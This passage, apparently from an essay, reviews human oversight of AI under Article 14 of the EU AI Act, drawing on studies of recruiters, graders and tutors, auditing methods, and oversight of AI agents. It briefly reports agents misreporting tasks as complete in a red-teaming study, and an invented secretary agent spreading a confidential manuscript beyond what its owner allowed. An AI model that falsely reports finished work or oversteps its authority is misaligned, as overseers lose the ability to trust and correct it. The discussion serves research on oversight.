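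The largest recent study of biased output comes from recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter first saw a list of candidates recommended by an AI system, which they could check or skip. They then searched a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand, with names, photos and gender hidden.

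Kaya and Bogers compared how evenly each method treated women and men, given the candidates' qualifications. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI system alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

This is encouraging, and it comes from real work on a large scale. But the recruiters chose which vacancies to handle with the AI system's help, often based on the job's apparent difficulty or its industry, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed to begin with. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired. The recruiters added candidates of their own, so they did more than supervise. Kaya and Bogers think the arrangement fits Sterz and colleagues' preconditions, but they did not test which of those preconditions accounted for the results.

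Sterz et al. (2024) also review two less encouraging results. In one study, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when helped by a high-quality AI system, apparently because they stopped paying attention. In another, an AI system produced gender-balanced shortlists, but human decision-makers with strong preferences brought the bias back in some professions.

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues shows another way results can mislead. Participants offered only one action were the most accurate, but a machine that took that action automatically would have done at least as well. We can therefore learn little about the person from good joint performance unless we also know how the machine would have done alone. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to accuracy, and participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues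 ask whether the law should require a human at all if performance improves only when the human has no meaningful choice left. Because the system never removed the correct action, the experiment can't show whether people would notice if it did.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science supervised an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer, and found this inefficient and frustrating. Later they proposed checking only a selection, such as borderline cases or answers with full or zero marks. Some groups also discussed picking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

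The workshops did not measure how many marking errors anyone caught, but one participant's approach illustrates response bias. This participant looked only for students whom the AI system had marked too harshly, reasoning that too many points don't hurt a student. Two reviewers with equal sensitivity could thus change very different grades because they disagree about which errors matter.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) found the same problem over a longer period in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The assistant had 2,493 interactions in that time, far too many for anyone to follow live. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.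 They had reason to wonder, since the researchers used the comments to adjust the assistant only once, in week nine.

At that point the researchers also changed the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, and a discussion page let them share interesting ones. The tutors liked both but remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for interventions that don't visibly reach the system or the people it affects. In the 2024 paper's terms, the tutors noticed that they had very little causal power. The study had only eight tutors, too few to show how common this is.

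The tutors also had no agreed standard. One of them realised that he had treated something as a problem in one chat and as "the opposite" in another. Without a standard, no one can count hits or false alarms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker had already made this point about unfairness, where someone must first choose what counts as unfair. The tutors could not have solved this by learning more about the assistant, because someone with authority over the course had to decide how the assistant should behave.

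### Checklists and tests

An auditor who wants to know whether a university's oversight works has two basic options, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* The first is a checklist, which the auditor uses to confirm that the reviewer has had adequate training, that someone has told her about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This method is cheap and familiar, but the auditor can end up certifying oversight that doesn't work. Unica in the invented example could pass every item while more than doubling the number of errors.

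The second option is to test the reviewers. They supervise the system for a set time while the auditor records whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that this takes time and specialist knowledge, and that results from one workplace may not hold in another. Fairness is a problem for both options because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Without concrete standards, a company can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

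Sterz et al. (2024) suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result. This seems to trust checklists too much, because the dangerous case is when a checklist gives a clear but wrong result. Testing at least a sample of the reviewers who passed the checklist would be safer.

Such a test needn't be very large. Suppose the university gave Unica 250 old files whose correct scores it already knew, 200 of them scored correctly by the tool and 50 wrongly. With a false-alarm rate of 10% she would override about 20 of the good scores, and at the break-even rate of 3.7% only about seven, a noticeable difference. This would take her about 21 hours at five minutes a file, but more than six working weeks at an hour a file. She might also be more careful than usual if she knew it was a test. If the provider updated the tool, or someone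 else took over her job, the university might have to repeat the test.

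## What the definition adds to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and whether it fits AI agents

Sterz and colleagues applied their definition to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the body that develops a system and places it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority. If Unica's university bought its admissions tool from a software company, the company would be the provider and the university the deployer.

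Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable the oversight person to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26(2) adds a duty for deployers, who must choose suitable people and support them. Sterz and colleagues match these provisions to their conditions as follows:

| Provision | What the oversight person needs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | to understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | epistemic access |
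| 14(4)(b) | to stay aware of automation bias | epistemic access, self-control |
| 14(4)(c) | to interpret the output correctly | epistemic access |
| 14(4)(d) | to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | causal power, self-control |
| 14(4)(e) | to intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | causal power, self-control |
| 26(2) | competence, training, authority and support | epistemic access, causal power |

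The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do rather than what they want. Sterz and colleagues mention two partial substitutes. Point (b), on automation bias, may help a little because that bias can distort a person's intentions, and the Act's heavy fines give companies a reason to comply. Neither would do much about the racist reviewer in their example. He could satisfy all five points of the list, and any fine would fall on a company or university that might know nothing about him.

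The match with self-control is also looser than the table suggests. A provider can supply an override button, but it can't ensure that the person overseeing the system is able to contradict a computer or stay alert through several thousand files. The deployer has more influence over this, and the "support" that Article 26(2) requires could well include a manageable workload. Sterz and colleagues could therefore also have listed self-control under that article.

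### A list without a test

Sterz and colleagues call Article 14(4) a "loose collection" of items. Point (e) is so specific that it mentions a stop button, while point (a) requires an understanding of the system's limits but doesn't specify how deep that understanding must be. Point (b) mentions only one bias, although hindsight bias, exhaustion and low motivation can also impair oversight. Point (c) covers the system's output, but no point mentions its input.

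Alexa's case shows why inputs matter. Unica could have correctly interpreted the tool's output, a low score that meant rejection, and still missed the problem if she didn't know that the tool used a university ranking. However, the tool's reliance on that ranking is arguably one of the "limitations" that point (a) covers. Article 26(4) also requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and VDE, a German engineering association, lists this among the deployer's oversight tasks.

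A more serious criticism is that Article 14 contains no test of effectiveness. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but a court can still ask whether its oversight is effective under paragraph 1. Sterz and colleagues worry that standards bodies will write rules that courts reject, and that lower courts will apply the Act inconsistently. They offer their definition to both standards bodies and courts, and consider it more general and more useful in practice than the Act's own provisions.

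The definition is clearly more general than Article 14, but whether it is more useful depends on what the court has to decide. Suppose the dean restores the original scores every evening. The provider supplied a working override, so a judge who looked only at point (d) might find nothing wrong. With the idea of a pseudo-option, the judge would immediately see that the dean is the problem, though the word "authority" in Article 26(2) would support the same conclusion. The definition helps less if the dispute is about whether five minutes a file gave Unica sufficient knowledge. It requires enough knowledge for the context, which adds very little to "appropriate and proportionate".

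The four conditions also describe only the oversight person, not the organisations around her. If a court finds that Unica lacked epistemic access, it still has to work out whether the provider explained the tool badly or the university failed to train her. The Act divides such duties between the provider and the university, though not always sensibly.

### Who has to prevent automation bias?

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), Article 14(4)(b) seems to be the first provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but providers control only some of the causes, such as the interface and the instructions. Deployers control the workload, training and working environment, yet Article 26, which sets out their obligations, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading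 the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control.

Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. A provider might only put a warning in the manual, but in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, instructions didn't prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the provider must take measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. This reading fits the article's purpose better than its wording, which requires only that people "remain aware".

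Sterz et al. acknowledge that their reading could have a side effect. Because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, a provider that fears a fine may design its system to encourage overseers to override it. The extra errors would harm both the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. In the numerical example above, Unica already spoiled more scores than she corrected, and a stronger warning about automation bias could easily have made that worse.

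Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong approval doesn't show bias, since careful reviewers make mistakes too, and recreating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps for signs that a reviewer wasn't paying attention.

The provider, the employer and a court may disagree about the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI system selects three women and four men for interview. The provider's fairness rule requires the women's selection rate to be at least 80% of the men's, but it is 75%. The employer may still consider the result fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A court would apply discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on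 statistics. Without an agreed standard, nobody can prove that the person who approved the list relied too much on the system.

Article 14 doesn't apply to certain tools that only assist a human assessment, because Article 6(3) exempts them. Providers judge for themselves, before launch, whether their tool qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can lead people to defer to such a tool, so that its output becomes the real decision. Article 14, the one rule that mentions this bias, then doesn't apply.

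### Later deadlines and a draft standard

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that on 29 June 2026 the Council approved an amending regulation postponing them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems such as the admissions tool, and the later one to systems built into regulated products.

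A European committee has drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The table of contents lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act requires only awareness of it. No heading mentions effectiveness, so any definition of it would have to be among the draft's terms or objectives.

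The comment period ended on 7 October 2026, and DIN lists the text as a draft. Companies would get the presumption of compliance only if the EU cited a final version in its Official Journal. The first AI Act standard cited there, in October 2026, covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

A standards committee may therefore end up deciding how much is enough, a question that Sterz and colleagues left open. Deciding how much residual risk is tolerable is a value judgement, and the public has an interest in seeing how the committee makes it. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman called for more openness about this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

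### Gates and switches

Sterz and colleagues concede that their paper is better at judging whether oversight is effective than at identifying what counts as oversight. Baum and Laux (2026) try to fill this gap in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by distinguishing two positions a person can occupy. A "gate" is someone whose input the process needs to produce a decision, such as a person who must approve an action before a computer takes it. A "switch" is someone who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead, such as a person who has a limited time to veto the computer's action. For Baum and Laux, only a switch can be an overseer.

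Unica is a switch for the scores, which the tool produces without her and she can correct, and a gate for the rejections, which she issues. Baum and Laux warn that such a double role invites conflicts of interest and automation bias. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or having the system flag where the person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The program that compared Alexa with an invented applicant works similarly, but it casts doubt on the tool's score rather than Unica's judgement.

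The distinction helps explain why Article 14 could protect people better than the older Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. An employee who rubber-stamps automated decisions might satisfy Article 22, but she is only a gate and doesn't oversee the system. Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 22, however. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated even if the provider and the deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

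Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, and is in a position to do so, to reduce its risks substantially. This definition excludes anyone who merely rubber-stamps the system's decisions. But like the EDPS's definition, it already includes part of what makes oversight effective, so the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) adds less.

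Baum and Laux also distinguish three kinds of oversight by when a switch can act. In synchronous oversight, the person intervenes before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, they review past decisions and change how the system makes later ones. In anticipatory oversight, they set limits in advance and revise them based on experience. For example, emergency braking in a self-driving car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity still has some control over it.

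### The secretary agent

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking many steps on their own, often using other software. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents poorly because it is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that people mediate the system's effects. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It had lost money by the end of the month, but a supervisor who saw only one of those discounts might not have worried.

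Baum and colleagues base their argument on an invented agent of this kind. The head of a research group has an AI secretary that sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable on its own, for example because the slot is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them, and she neglects her duty to supervise them without deciding to. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a plausible reason to see it. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work has spread further than she would have allowed.

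She could approve every action before it happens, which would give her causal power over each message but technically make her a gate rather than an overseer. She would still have poor epistemic access to what matters, because no single refusal reveals the pattern. Her self-control would also be at risk, since few people stay attentive through dozens of approvals an hour, and if she did, she would be doing the secretary's job again.

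She could instead review the week's activity on Friday. This would improve her epistemic access, because she could see the pattern, and her self-control, because she could choose a time when she is alert. By then, though, she would have lost most of her causal power over that week's harm. She could apologise to the students and offer them new appointments, but six people would already have seen a manuscript.

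Baum and colleagues therefore want her to oversee the agent in advance as well. She writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the situations in which it must hand a matter back to her. For example, the agenda might give supervision requests priority over routine interviews and require her consent before a manuscript leaves the group. She then repeatedly inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. She still intervenes while the agent works, since the agenda also determines when it must call her in.

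This approach requires the least self-control from her while the agent is working, because she can write the agenda at her own pace. Baum and colleagues admit that regular inspection still takes time and attention. The approach also makes her intentions easier for others to check, because they can compare her agenda with what her role requires. If she doesn't care about her students, the agenda may show it. This partly addresses the condition that Article 14 leaves out.

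Epistemic access is harder to achieve, because she can forbid the pattern of refusals in advance only if she foresees it. Baum and colleagues expect her to discover some of her own commitments only when the agent violates them. The first version of an agenda will therefore miss things, and some students will be harmed before she corrects it. She also depends on accurate records. In a red-teaming study that Baum and colleagues cite, where researchers deliberately tried to make agents fail, some agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

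The overseer's causal power depends on whether the agent follows the agenda. If it doesn't, the agenda is a pseudo-option. Baum and colleagues require a system that can represent her reasons without reducing them to a rigid list of rules, keeps records she can realistically read, and applies her revisions reliably and in time. They think current agents do not meet these requirements, and they conclude that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that can't meet them. They leave open whether deploying one anyway would also violate Article 14.

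The secretary would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it, but it would apply to an agent that screened doctoral applicants. For such agents, Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with the Act, and they match their requirements to points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). They don't match any to point (b), which covers automation bias, although someone who skims an agent's tidy weekly log is clearly at risk of it. Writing the agenda would normally be the deployer's job under Article 26. It is unclear whether this could count as a "substantial modification" of the system, which would give the deployer a provider's duties as well.

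### An illusion of control

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of paperwork. An organisation could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file reports without changing anything the agent does, and the paperwork would look like control. This is a new form of Green's worry about human oversight, and Baum and colleagues take it seriously.

Baum and colleagues admit that their approach does not prevent the illusion, but reply that it makes the illusion easier to recognise. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a compliance form, and an inspection that follows patterns over time looks different from record-keeping. The head of the group also remains answerable for harm within her role, however complete her files are.

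The reply is honest, but it depends heavily on other people. Someone has to examine the agenda and notice that it is empty. The neglected student has the strongest reason to look, but may have neither access to the agenda nor the standing to complain. By the time anyone has to answer for the neglect, the student may also have lost a term's supervision.

They hold that an agent follows an agenda only if changing the agenda would change its behaviour, which suggests a more direct check. The head of the group can give a copy of the agent the same batch of old requests twice, once with supervision marked as a priority and once without. If it refuses the students both times, the agenda has given her no causal power over those refusals.
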